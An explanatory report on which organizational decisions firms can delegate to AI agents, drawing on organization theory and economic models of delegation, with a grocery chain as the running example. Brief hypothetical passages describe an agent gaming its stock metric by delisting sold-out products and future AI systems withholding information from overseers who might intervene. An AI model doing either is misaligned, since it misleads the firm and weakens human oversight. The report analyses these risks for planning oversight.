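# Which organizational decisions can safely be delegated to AI agents: what the structure of a decision does and does not tell us

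## What it means to delegate a decision to an AI agent

Delegating a decision to an AI agent means giving a software system the authority to decide and act without a person approving each decision. Companies now do this for changes to live software, purchasing, and negotiations over small supply contracts, and they must choose which decisions still need a person. Organization theorists have long sorted decisions by how clear their goals are, how well people understand cause and effect, and how often the decision comes up. Companies could use these criteria to delegate clear, routine decisions and keep the rest, but the evidence on whether this works is hard to interpret without a few definitions.

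An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with tools, so its output is an action and not only advice. Its core is a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes the software that a model needs around it before it can act. This software defines the available tools, keeps a record of earlier steps, holds the login credentials and determines when to stop. The model proposes a step, the software executes it, and the result returns to the model as input for the next step, in a repeating loop. Because permissions are set outside the model, a firm can decide what powers, if any, to give a model regardless of how capable it is.

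A grocery chain might use an AI agent to restock its shops. Every night the agent would read sales and stock counts, forecast demand for the next few days and send orders to suppliers. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) lists stock replenishment among the decisions that firms can delegate while people set the constraints.

Delegating to an agent means giving it authority and responsibility along with the work, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define the term in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. This raises the question of who answers for the result. Trumpler and colleagues separate authority, meaning which decisions an agent may take, from autonomy, meaning how independently it takes them. If the grocery chain gave its agent authority over all dairy orders up to €5,000 and still had a buyer confirm every one, the agent would have a good deal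 of authority on paper, but the chain would have delegated hardly anything.

### From advice to acting alone

An agent that only advises proposes an order, and the buyer places it. An agent that acts after approval prepares the order and sends it once the buyer agrees. Under monitoring, the agent sends orders itself while the buyer watches and can stop it. An agent that acts alone sends them with nobody watching, though somebody may check the records later. Delegation begins with monitoring, because that is the first level at which an order goes out unless the buyer stops it.

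Scales of this kind are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by whether the person acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The agent turns to an approver only in risky situations specified beforehand, so an approver has already delegated most decisions. A grocery buyer who confirms orders above €5,000 and lets the rest through is an approver in this sense. Many real arrangements probably work this way, with different degrees of delegation for different orders.

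Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple one can run unattended all day on a narrow task. Trumpler and colleagues tested a related idea in the beer distribution game, a simulated supply chain in which each company orders from the next one up. Autonomy was only weakly linked to costs, and the direction of the link depended on the agent's position in the chain. Companies far from the customer gained from more autonomy, while those close to the customer did worse. This is one simulation of one supply chain, but it does not support the idea that a capable agent should simply have more autonomy.

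### Where a person can step in

Human oversight is any opportunity for a person to limit, approve, stop, correct or audit what an agent does. The grocery chain has four such opportunities over the course of an order.

Before the agent starts, someone can set its goals and limits, such as a spending cap, a list of permitted suppliers, or a target for how often shelves may run empty. This takes little effort, since a single choice governs thousands of orders. But it only covers what people thought of in advance. Zhu and Cai point out that a sequence of permitted actions can add up to an outcome that nobody would have permitted. For example, a hundred orders just below the spending cap can fill the warehouse.

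Most people who talk of keeping a human "in the loop" have in mind a person approving single actions. That person can override the agent, which means replacing its decision with their own, as the buyer does by cutting an order from 400 cartons to 250. Zhu and Cai list several ways this control can fail, even though it looks like the strongest one. People get used to clicking yes, and requests can come too often, be too technical for the person reading them, or arrive after the decision that mattered.

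Watching and interrupting takes less attention per order, but it gives the buyer control only if they notice a bad order and stop it before the lorry leaves. Tomašev and colleagues connect this to span of control, the management question of how many workers one manager can supervise; with agents, the question is how many one person can watch without tiring and missing things.

An audit comes too late to fix last night's order, but it lets the firm correct later ones, provided the auditor uses evidence from outside the agent's own account, such as delivery notes and records of discarded food. Audits suit errors that repeat and that the firm can tolerate a few times.

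### Three causes of one bad order

One morning a shop receives three times as much yoghurt as it can sell. There are at least three different explanations.

The agent may lack the ability. It had the sales history and the supplier's price list, but it confused cartons with single pots.

The agent may instead lack the facts it needs. Its forecast was sensible given what it could read, but the school across the road had closed for the holidays, and no system the agent could access recorded this.

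The remaining explanation is misspecification, a gap between the goal an agent was given, or inferred, and what the organization wanted. The agent followed the chain's instruction to keep shelves from running empty, but nobody had told it that throwing food away is also expensive. Tomašev and colleagues define the narrower term "reward misspecification" as designers giving an AI system an imperfect or incomplete objective. They pair it with reward hacking, where the system exploits a loophole in the objective. For example, if the chain scored its agent on the share of listed products in stock, the agent could raise its score by delisting whatever had run out.

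The result for the yoghurt is the same in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy. A better model or better testing before launch addresses the confusion over cartons, and a feed of school holidays supplies the missing fact. Neither corrects the wrong goal, and a more capable agent may make matters worse by keeping the shelves full more reliably. More data will not help either if the chain has never decided how much waste it will accept to keep shelves full. Shop managers and the finance department may well disagree about that, in which case the problem is goal ambiguity.

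Review also works differently in each case. A buyer who walks past the school every morning will catch the second error immediately. If neither the buyer nor the agent knows how the chain weighs waste against empty shelves, the buyer can still approve or reject the order but has no standard to check it against.

In practice, these causes are hard to tell apart. Tomašev and colleagues note that experienced people often give underspecified requests because they wrongly assume that a less experienced person knows what they know. When a veteran buyer says "Keep us stocked," the request has many unstated limits. If an agent broke one of them, it would be hard to say whether it lacked a fact or had the wrong goal.

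### What "safely" means

It is useful to call delegation without review safe when review would cost at least as much as the expected loss it would prevent. Expected loss is the average loss across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, so it includes rare disasters as well as daily waste. If checking an order takes €4 of a buyer's time and prevents €1 of loss on average, the chain can safely skip the check. Some orders will still be wrong, because no agent or buyer gets every order right. Formal models of delegation set out this calculation in full.

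An agent that places terrible orders passes the test if its reviewer is useless, because review then prevents nothing. So the test can only settle whether to add review once an agent has the decision. Deciding whether the agent should have it at all requires comparing the agent with the person who would otherwise decide. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that for high-consequence work, rigorous monitoring can cost so much that a human delegate is cheaper.

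Zhu and Cai propose a stricter standard, justified delegation, under which a firm should widen what an agent may do only where evidence supports, among other things, its ability to detect failures and recover from them. Unlike the cost test, this standard does not let a firm rely on an optimistic guess about its losses.

### Structure is not stakes

Decision structure is how much people know beforehand about a decision's goal, its options, and the relevant causes and effects. A decision is well-structured if the goal, the options and the test of success come with the task, and ill-structured if someone still has to work them out. Structure is separate from stakes, which are how much the organization loses if the decision is wrong, including whether it can undo the damage.

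Tomašev and colleagues separate stakes from structure in their list of eleven task characteristics. Criticality and reversibility describe stakes, while uncertainty and subjectivity (how far success is a matter of taste) describe structure. Their example of a highly subjective task is designing a compelling logo, but a first draft can be thrown away with no loss. An instruction to delete a database is perfectly clear, but the deletion may be impossible to reverse.

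The grocery chain's decisions include every combination of structure and stakes. Tonight's milk order is clear, and a mistake would cost little. Paying a large invoice is just as clear, but the money may not come back. Choosing which local jams to try on one shelf in one shop is vague but low-stakes, while dropping the supplier that serves half the region is vague and high-stakes. People tend to think of the milk and the supplier and forget the other two, which may be why they so often confuse structure with stakes. Feng and colleagues recommend their lowest level of autonomy for "high-stakes, high-expertise workflows", a phrase that combines the two. If review proves worthwhile for decisions like dropping the supplier, that result alone doesn't show whether the reason was the vagueness or the money at stake.

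### How capable agents are, and who uses them

Agents have improved quickly. In the original study of WebArena, a set of tasks on replica websites, the best agent completed 14% of tasks and people completed 78%. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent later reached 58%, which Zhu and Cai already cite as a past result. They also report that the tasks agents can complete half the time are rapidly getting longer, measured by how long they take a person. But in their review, which runs to the end of August 2026, the evidence that agents can act in more places is stronger than the evidence that anyone can verify what they did. Inconsistency is also a problem for tasks that recur every night, because an agent that succeeds nine times in ten has only about a 35% chance of completing ten independent orders without an error.

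Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely between surveys. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that 25.0% of establishments in the US Census Bureau's business survey used AI and 28.2% expected to use it within six months. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that in the surveys up to October, an average of 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. Willison also notes that the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025 and has since asked about its use in any business function, so the earlier and later figures are not comparable. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI.

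These figures count any use of AI, including a chatbot that drafts emails. McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%.

Survey results differ more sharply on how much these agents may decide. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that 90% of retailers and all wholesalers in its survey restrict agents to looking things up, which would make the grocery chain's agent rare. But in a survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government by the consultancy EY and Oxford Economics, 41% said their organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 19% said agents could sign and execute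 contracts. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) adds that 65% could halt an agent immediately and that 99% had seen at least one problem or near miss in the past year, though the severity of these incidents is unknown. The samples differ, and respondents can interpret "material" differently, so neither survey gives a reliable count of delegated decisions.

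*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a drop among firms that already run autonomous agents. In July, 75% of them let agents make some changes to live software on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August, the share was 56%. Such a large drop in one month is probably due in part to differences in who answered, but it does not look like steadily growing trust.

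Firms are now choosing which decisions to delegate to AI agents, and two questions bear on whether they choose well. The first is whether unclear goals make misspecification worse. They plausibly do, because an agent without a clear goal has to supply one itself, but a clear instruction can also be wrong, as it was in the yoghurt example. The second is whether the type of decision predicts where oversight helps. When a decision is unclear, the agent can go wrong in more ways, but the reviewer also has less basis for judging what it did.

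## How organization theory classifies decisions

Organization theorists have been sorting decisions since the late 1950s, when firms were starting to buy computers and deciding how to use them. Most of their schemes sort decisions by how "structured" they are, but a decision can be structured in at least three ways. It may recur often, people may understand what causes good or bad results, and they may agree on the goals. A decision can be structured in one of these ways but not the others. For example, a grocery chain may hire shop managers every month without knowing what makes a good one. A firm that plans to delegate its structured decisions therefore has to say which kind of structure it means.

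### How often a decision comes up

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, drew the best-known distinction, between programmed and nonprogrammed decisions, in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Morton, 1971) quotes his definitions. A decision is programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and the organization has worked out a definite procedure for it. It is nonprogrammed to the extent that it is "novel, unstructured and consequential", so the organization must rely on its general problem-solving ability. Simon treated these as two ends of a scale.

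By this definition, a firm can delegate a decision once it has a procedure for it. A shop that refunds spoiled yoghurt twenty times a week has had plenty of chances to develop one. But Simon gives three reasons why a decision may lack a procedure: it has not arisen before, its nature is hard to determine, or it is so important that it deserves individual treatment. A frequent decision can also be important. If the grocery chain renews forty shop leases a year, it surely has a procedure for them, but each renewal commits it to years of rent, so the definition does not settle whether that decision is programmed.

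Even a decision that comes up only once can have regular parts. Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret (1976) studied 25 strategic decisions in *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes* and derived a general model, which Nickols (2015) reproduces in *Strategic Decision Making*. In this model, managers first recognize and diagnose a problem. They then search for a ready-made solution or design a new one. To select an option, they screen the candidates, weigh the remaining ones by analysis, judgment or bargaining, and obtain authorization. Events inside or outside the firm, or a new option that arrives late, can interrupt the process.

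One way to apply the model is to delegate steps of a decision instead of the whole. An agent could search for suppliers and screen them while the directors bargain. But interruptions may change the problem before the agent reports back.

Mintzberg and colleagues open the paper (reprinted in Value Investing World, 2007) by complaining that management science had shaped routine work at the lower and middle levels but had almost no influence at the top, where firms most needed better methods. They feared that firms would pursue the wrong course more efficiently. A firm that gives agents only its most repetitive decisions runs the same risk.

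### How well people understand cause and effect

The sociologist Charles Perrow sorted work by two properties in *A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations* (1967). Talking About Organizations' *Comparative Analysis of Organizations* calls them variability (how far the work departs from routine) and analyzability (how far staff can handle exceptional cases by standard methods). Together they give four kinds of work. Routine work has few exceptions, and staff know how to analyze them. Engineering work has many exceptions, but staff can still analyze them. Craft work has few exceptions, but handling them takes experience and feel. Nonroutine work has many exceptions and no reliable way to analyze them.

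Under Perrow's scheme, exceptions alone are not a reason to keep a decision with people. Promotions, heatwaves and school holidays all disrupt the milk order, but a forecaster can estimate how each affects sales. A cheese buyer who rejects one wheel in fifty by its smell meets fewer exceptions but would be harder to replace. One reasonable way to tell which kind of work staff do is to ask them to write down how they deal with an exception.

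Gorry and Morton assess how structured a decision is by looking at three phases, which they take from Simon: intelligence (noticing that something needs deciding), design (working out the options) and choice. A decision is fully structured only if the firm can write rules for all three. Their example is a simple stock reorder, where demand, delivery times and costs are known fairly accurately. When stock falls to a set level, the system detects that an order is needed. A formula then gives the quantity, and the choice is automatic.

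The usual formula is the economic order quantity, √(2DK/h), where D is yearly demand, K is the cost of placing an order and h is the cost of holding one unit for a year. If the grocery chain sells 10,000 cartons of long-life milk a year, pays €8 to place an order and €4 a year to hold a carton, it should order 200 cartons at a time.

If the firm lacks rules for one or two of the phases, the decision is semi-structured, and the manager and the computer can share it. For example, if only finding the problem is difficult, Gorry and Morton would have people and the computer search for it together and leave design and choice to the computer. If the firm has rules for none of the phases, the computer can only supply data and display it usefully.

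Their grid combines this scale with three levels of management: operational control of specific tasks, management control of how people use resources, and strategic planning of the firm's objectives. The rank of the person who makes a decision is a poor guide to whether software could make it. Choosing where to build a factory is strategic but largely structured, because economic models can mostly determine the answer. Deciding which job to run on which machine is operational, but it was unstructured in 1971 because nobody had a good automatic method.

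*A Framework for Management Information Systems* presents a planning tool whose categories rest mostly on examples. *An Experimental Validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton Framework* reports a laboratory study of MBA students that found firm support for the assumption that different types of system require different information. How well the students could distinguish the qualities of information depended partly on how the researchers presented those qualities. The experiment did not test whether organizations make better decisions when they delegate according to the framework.

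### Whether people agree on the goal

James Thompson and Arthur Tuden added the missing dimension, agreement, in 1959. They classified decisions by whether the people involved agree on what causes what and on what they want. MDWiki's *James D. Thompson* describes how people decide in each case. If they agree on both, they can compute the answer. If they agree only on what they want, they rely on judgment, an educated guess based on experience. If they agree only on the causes, they bargain until they reach a compromise. If they agree on neither, often in a crisis, they look to a charismatic leader for inspiration.

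A firm can delegate computation to an agent, and perhaps judgment too, if the agent guesses at least as well as the person it replaces, which the firm can measure. Compromise is different because the parties have to accept the result. If the finance department wants less waste and the shop managers want fuller shelves, an agent that picks a point halfway between them has settled the dispute without the authority to do so. The agent could still draft offers or calculate their cost. It's hard to see what delegating inspiration to software would mean.

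Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, make a related distinction between uncertainty and equivocality. Uncertainty is a lack of information. Equivocality means that people interpret the same situation in conflicting ways, so they may not even agree on what to ask. They infer that lack of clarity is a major problem for managers and lack of data is not. When a decision involves uncertainty, a firm can delegate it and give the agent more data, but when it involves equivocality, people should talk to each other before anyone writes the agent's instructions.

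Equivocality overlaps with goal ambiguity, but a situation can be equivocal even when the goal is clear. Suppose sales of fresh bread are falling. The bakery manager blames the recipe and the finance director blames the price, though both want to sell more bread. An experiment with prices in ten shops might well settle the disagreement.

Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, go further and drop the assumption that organizations have consistent goals. They describe "organized anarchies", in which preferences are inconsistent, members do not understand the organization's processes, and participants in a decision come and go. Universities are their main example, though they think the description fits part of almost any organization some of the time.

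In such an organization, problems, solutions, people and occasions for deciding arrive separately, and participants dump them together like rubbish in a can. A solution can come before its problem. Cohen and colleagues describe a computer bought for the payroll as "an answer actively looking for a question", and a firm that has just bought an AI agent may also have a solution without a clear problem. Their model does not include a list of decisions to delegate, but applying it would mean finding out which problem, if any, a decision is meant to solve before giving the decision to anyone.

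### Five decisions of one retailer

In *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh extend this tradition to AI by comparing decisions on five factors: how precisely the firm can specify what to search for, how much people need to understand the reasoning, how many alternatives there are, how fast the answer must come, and how replicable the outcome must be. Full delegation suits decisions where the search can be specified precisely, people need little explanation, there are many alternatives, the answer must come fast, and the same inputs should give the same answer. For other decisions, they propose that people and AI work in sequence, or that the firm combine separate judgments from each.

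The table applies these schemes to five of the grocery chain's decisions: a €6 refund for spoiled food, a stock reorder, a shortlist of applicants to manage a shop, the choice of a supplier for half the region, and entry into a neighboring country. The model of Mintzberg and colleagues has no row because it covers only strategic decisions. Some of the placements are debatable, and another retailer might classify the same decisions differently.

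| Scheme | Small refund | Stock reorder | Hiring shortlist | Key supplier | New market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon (1960) | Programmed | Programmed | Programmed | Nonprogrammed | Nonprogrammed |
| Gorry and Morton | Structured, operational | Structured, operational | Semi-structured, management control | Semi-structured, strategic | Unstructured, strategic |
| Thompson and Tuden | Computation | Computation, or compromise if people dispute how much waste to accept | Judgment | Compromise | Inspiration |
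| Perrow | Routine | Engineering | Craft | Engineering | Nonroutine |
| Daft and Lengel | Little of either problem | Uncertainty | Uncertainty and some equivocality | Mainly equivocality | Both |
| Cohen and colleagues | Not an anarchy | Not an anarchy | Unclear causes | Inconsistent preferences | All three properties |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Delegate | Delegate | AI narrows the field, people choose | People decide, with AI advice | People decide |

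The refund and the new market are at opposite ends in every row, but few managers would need a scheme to classify those two decisions. The schemes differ on the decisions in between, where managers are more likely to need help.

The hiring shortlist shows the difference most clearly. The chain recruits shop managers every month, with a standard form and a scoring sheet, so by Simon's definition the decision is programmed and ready to delegate. But nobody at the chain can predict with much confidence which applicants will do well, so Thompson and Tuden would call the decision a matter of judgment, and Perrow would call it craft work.

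Repeating a decision helps people to understand causes only if they see the results. With the stock reorder, the chain learns within days how much milk it sold, and that data will in time reveal the causes. The shortlist gives much poorer feedback, because it takes a year or more to see how a new manager does, and the chain never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

The supplier decision, by contrast, comes up perhaps once in five years, so Simon would class it as nonprogrammed. Yet staff understand most of the causes and effects, since they can analyze price, distance and delivery record. They disagree about goals: the finance director wants the lowest price, while the regional manager wants to buy from local farms. Under Simon's classification, people would keep the whole decision because it is rare and important. Under Perrow's, an agent would compare the bids, and under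 Thompson and Tuden's, the two managers would bargain. The chain can combine these approaches by having the agent compare the bids and the managers then bargain over the results.

The schemes nearly agree on the stock reorder. They differ if the chain has never decided how much waste it will accept, because the most routine decision in the business then involves a hidden dispute over goals. This is the yoghurt problem again, and neither Simon's 1960 definition nor Perrow's two properties would reveal it.

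The table shows almost nothing about how much the chain could lose. Only Simon's definition refers directly to stakes, because he includes "consequential" in the meaning of nonprogrammed. A chain that delegated everything on the left of the table would still need to set a spending limit.

### Structure depends on who is solving the problem

All these placements assume a particular decision maker. Simon (1973) argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* that no real boundary separates well-structured problems from ill-structured ones, and that the difference depends on the power of the solver.

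Simon lists six requirements for a well-structured problem. First, there must be a definite test for a solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Second, the solver must be able to represent the starting point, the goal and every state it might consider on the way. Third, it must be able to represent the moves between those states and, fourth, anything it may learn about the problem. Fifth, if the problem involves acting on the world, the solver's model must predict the effects of its actions with complete accuracy. Sixth, all of this must take only a practicable amount of computation and search. What is practicable depends on the solver's computing power, so the same problem can be well-structured for a fast machine and ill-structured for a slow one.

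Few real problems meet the criteria for being well structured. Even chess, with its fixed rules and clear aim, falls short. Every position has a best move in principle, but no player can search far enough to be sure of finding it. A chess program picks the move that scores highest on an approximate measure, and that move may still lose. Simon remarked on the "modest ability" of the best programs of his day, but later programs beat the world champion at the same game, with the same rules and aim.

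Designing a house, Simon's example, meets almost none of these criteria. The client names a number of rooms and a rough budget, but there is no definite test for a good house, and a new idea could always add to the list of possible materials. Even with a careful model, an architect cannot predict everything about the finished building. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked.

Architects cope by working on one part at a time. When they turn to the heating, they recall the indoor temperature the house needs, the coldest expected weather and how much heat the walls lose, and for a while they have a well-structured problem. Simon concludes that designing a house is well-structured "in the small" and ill-structured "in the large".

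This helps delegation, because a firm can break even a vague decision into parts that an agent can handle. Deciding whether to enter a new country, for example, includes estimating rents, listing suppliers and checking food-labeling rules. But Simon also notes that the solution to one part can undo the solution to another, and that the architect may satisfy a requirement early on, then forget it and violate it later. Zhu and Cai's warning that permitted actions can add up to a bad outcome is a version of the same problem. Somebody still has to check that the parts fit together, and that task is harder to delegate because it remains unstructured.

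If structure depends on the solver, the set of decisions that a firm can delegate will grow as machines improve. Gorry and Morton had already noticed that the line between structured and unstructured decisions on their grid "is moving down over time". Well-paid middle managers used to decide when to reorder stock, and a good one made a visible difference to profits. By 1971 the order-quantity formula did better on average than most people, at least for standard items. Gorry and Morton did not expect managers to run out of work, because for every problem managers solved there were ten more waiting.

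*The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (Reed, 2016) reviews Simon's argument after more than forty years of further research. It supports the claim that the same principles of information processing apply to all problems, but adds that they apply differently as problems become less structured. Simon also explained much of an expert's skill as recognition, in which a familiar feature of the problem calls up relevant knowledge from memory. If intuition is only recognition, a machine with a large enough memory can have it too. *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"* (Mintzberg, 1977) began to question Simon's view of intuition.

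Simon's argument also applies to whoever reviews the agent's work. Planning deliveries to 300 shops may be a well-structured problem for an agent that can compare millions of routes, while the manager who has to approve the plan can hardly follow it. With some problems this does not matter, because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Simon's example is a formal proof, which a mechanical checker can verify. But with a route plan, the manager can easily confirm that every shop gets a delivery, but not that the plan is close to the cheapest. So a decision can become more structured for the agent without becoming easier to oversee.

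### Can a better model settle what an organization wants?

The shifting line between decisions machines can and cannot make is good evidence about recurrence and causes, because machines now handle more cases, search further and predict better than they used to. It is much less clear that they can supply a missing goal, since the chess programs improved at a game whose aim was already fixed.

Ordering fresh food shows the limits of better prediction. According to a standard formula for perishable stock, a shop should order enough that the probability of meeting all the day's demand equals s/(s + w), where s is the cost of being one carton short and w is the cost of throwing one away. Suppose the finance department puts both at €1, which gives a probability of 50%. The shop managers think an empty shelf drives customers away and put s at €4, which gives 80%. If both use the same forecast,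 a bell curve centered on 100 cartons with a standard deviation of 20, finance would order 100 cartons and the managers 117.

If a better model cuts the standard deviation to 5, finance still orders 100 and the managers order 104. With a perfect forecast, both would order what the shop was going to sell. Their views on waste would be the same, but their disagreement would no longer affect the order, because it was about how to share the risk of a forecast error. A better model can therefore sometimes remove the need to settle a goal, which is a point in the optimists' favor.

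The supplier decision is different because even a perfect prediction might not settle it. The directors could learn from a perfect model that buying from local farms will cost exactly €400,000 a year more, and the regional manager may think that worth paying while the finance director does not. The figure might change one director's mind, particularly if they had expected a very different sum. But it could also change neither, since they disagree about what the money is worth spending on.

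An agent might try to infer the goal from past decisions. If the chain's orders have always implied the same trade-off between waste and empty shelves, then the chain had a goal but never wrote it down, and the agent can learn it from the data. But suppose the northern shops have been throwing away three cartons to avoid one empty shelf, and the southern shops only one. An agent that averages them will throw away two, a policy nobody chose. That policy may be sensible, but adopting it is a decision about goals, and the agent would be making it without anyone noticing.

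In his own account of organizations, Simon leaves this part to people. He quotes a 1923 description of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords set out the speed, guns and armor they wanted, and one group of specialists after another worked on its own part. Each part was fairly well-structured. When the requirements conflicted, the specialists met to find the compromises that would harm the ship least. Some fourteen departments helped settle the details, and the completed design went to the Board for approval. Specialist knowledge supplied the requirements, but the specialists had to bargain over which ones to sacrifice, and someone with authority had to accept the result.

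Simon observes that problems mostly arrive ill-structured and become well-structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. In 1971 an analyst did this by working with managers to model how they decided. An AI agent can do much of this work alone, turning an instruction such as "Keep us stocked" into a goal, some limits and a test of success. Simon warned that solvers tend to fit new information to the patterns they already have, so "the world as perceived is better structured than the raw world outside". An agent may therefore misspecify the problem by treating a vague instruction as a clear one, and its orderly plan won't show the buyer what it had to fill in.

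### Finding out goals by acting

The argument so far assumes that an organization should know what it wants before it delegates, but Cohen and colleagues would object that organizations often act first and learn what they want from the results. They write that an organized anarchy "discovers preferences through action more than it acts on the basis of preferences". Similarly, people often learn what they want from a house by rejecting an architect's drawings. If goals emerge this way, a firm that waits for clear goals may never get them, and an agent that produces drafts and small trials cheaply could help it find them sooner.

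This is a strong reply, and it fits some of the grocery chain's decisions well. Nobody knows what the chain wants from a shelf of local jams. An agent could stock twelve jams for a month. After seeing which sold and which drew complaints, the manager might discover something she probably would not have learned in a planning meeting, which is that she cares more about having something to talk about with regulars than about the margin.

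But she learns this only because she is paying attention. Cohen and colleagues' computer simulation of their theory shows what can happen otherwise. Ten decision makers face ten choices and twenty problems over twenty periods. Problems become attached to choices, and each decision maker puts effort into whichever available choice is closest to completion. A choice is complete once the effort spent on it matches what its attached problems require. Across 324 versions of the simulation, the organization completed nine of the ten choices on average but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. Only about 40% of the choices solved any problem. The organization made the rest either before any problem was attached to them or after the attached problems had moved to another choice.

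In one version of the model that is especially relevant to delegation, any problem could attach to any choice, but each choice had its own single decision maker. This organization made virtually every decision with little effort but solved virtually no problems, even as the workload changed. These results follow from the model's assumptions, and the model doesn't measure whether decisions were good, so the results don't predict how a real firm would do. Still, a firm that assigns one agent to each type of decision has a similar structure, and it could complete far more decisions than before while learning very little about what it wants.

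Learning by acting also depends on being able to reverse the action. Simon points out that a real chess move differs from an imagined one because the player cannot take it back. The chain can take the jams off the shelf at the end of the month, but if it enters a neighboring country to find out whether it wants to be there, it will have signed leases and hired staff by the time it knows. It could start with one shop on a short lease and let an agent run much of the trial, as long as the directors review the results themselves before leasing a second shop.

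## Formal models of when to delegate and when to review

Economists model delegation as a trade-off between knowledge and control. Whoever is closest to a decision usually knows most about it, but their goals may differ slightly from the boss's. The early models were about people, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI agents, but one of the main reasons for delegating to a person does not.

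### Authority on paper and in practice

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss with formal authority can reverse anything a subordinate proposes. But if she knows much less than he does and their interests are not too far apart, she does better to approve his proposal than to choose something herself, so he has real authority. An overloaded boss approves many proposals she would have rejected if she'd had time to look into them.

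In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise the probability by working harder. The boss's favorite project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favorite is worth a fraction α of that on average, so α measures how well his interests match hers. If she keeps formal authority, she picks her favorite when she is informed and otherwise approves whatever an informed subordinate suggests. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can expect

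EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If she delegates, the subordinate picks his own favorite when he is informed and otherwise takes her suggestion, which gives her

eαB + (1 − e)EB.

The difference is Ee(1 − α)B. Formal authority matters only when both of them are informed, because otherwise one follows the other. The difference is never negative, so the boss would not gain from delegating if it changed nobody's effort. In the model, delegation benefits the boss mainly because it encourages the subordinate, who has more reason to investigate when she cannot overrule him.

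Suppose the grocery chain's best promotion is worth €100,000, head office has a 30% chance of identifying it, and a regional manager's favorite is worth half as much to the chain. If the manager has a 40% chance of identifying his favorite, the chain can expect €44,000 if it keeps authority and €38,000 if it delegates. But if the freedom to decide makes him work harder and raises his chance to 80%, the chain can expect €46,000 from delegating.

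This benefit mostly disappears with an AI agent. Today's agents do not put in less effort because a buyer overrules them, and the firm sets how much computing an agent spends on a problem regardless of who has the final word. A firm therefore needs other reasons to delegate to an agent, such as speed or the time it saves. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) suggests that future systems that act strategically may be an exception, because they might gather or share less information if they expected a well-informed person to intervene. The problem of the overloaded boss still applies fully to anyone who approves an agent's orders all day.

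In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss has more reason to delegate decisions that matter little to her or on which she can trust the subordinate, and more reason to keep those she already knows well. They note that companies often leave purchasing and short-term investment to divisions, but keep advertising and union bargaining at headquarters because these affect the rest of the firm. These criteria concern stakes, trust and side effects more than whether a decision is well-structured.

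They also describe a middle course, contingent delegation, in which the subordinate can start without approval but the boss can stop him later at a cost. If stopping a promotion costs €20,000, head office will let a €5,000 mistake run but stop a €50,000 one. This arrangement resembles an AI agent acting while a person monitors it.

### Asking for advice or delegating the decision

A boss can also ask a better-informed subordinate for advice and then decide herself. Dessein (2002) finds in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that she does better to delegate the decision, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

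Suppose daily demand for milk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 cartons. A shop manager knows the figure, but he always wants ten cartons more than head office does. If he places the order, head office gets ten cartons too many every day. If he only advises, head office discounts his figure because it knows he has a reason to exaggerate, and he knows this, so an exact figure from him means little. The most he can credibly report is whether demand is below or above 30, and head office then orders 15 or 65. (When demand is exactly 30, he wants 40 cartons, which is midway between the two orders, so he has no reason to lie.) The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is then about 17.5 cartons, compared with ten if he decides. If he wanted 30 cartons more than head office does, it could believe nothing he said, but ordering 50 every day would still be slightly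 better than letting him decide.

Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the boss worse off unless the conflict is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* finds the opposite in a different setting. There, the veto is better at any feasible level of conflict if the threat of it makes the subordinate drop poor proposals he would otherwise carry out, and if such proposals are common enough.

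Both results depend on the subordinate anticipating how the boss will react, which an AI agent may not do. If the agent reports the order it would place, and the buyer knows that its orders are ten cartons too high, she can subtract ten. The only drawback of asking for advice is then the time it takes her. But review will not deter an agent from making poor proposals if it does not anticipate rejection.

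The choice between delegating and asking for advice also changes when the boss does not know how far the subordinate's aims differ from hers. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) shows that she may then prefer advice. An organization with unsettled goals is in a similar position, since it cannot say how far its agent's aims differ from its own.

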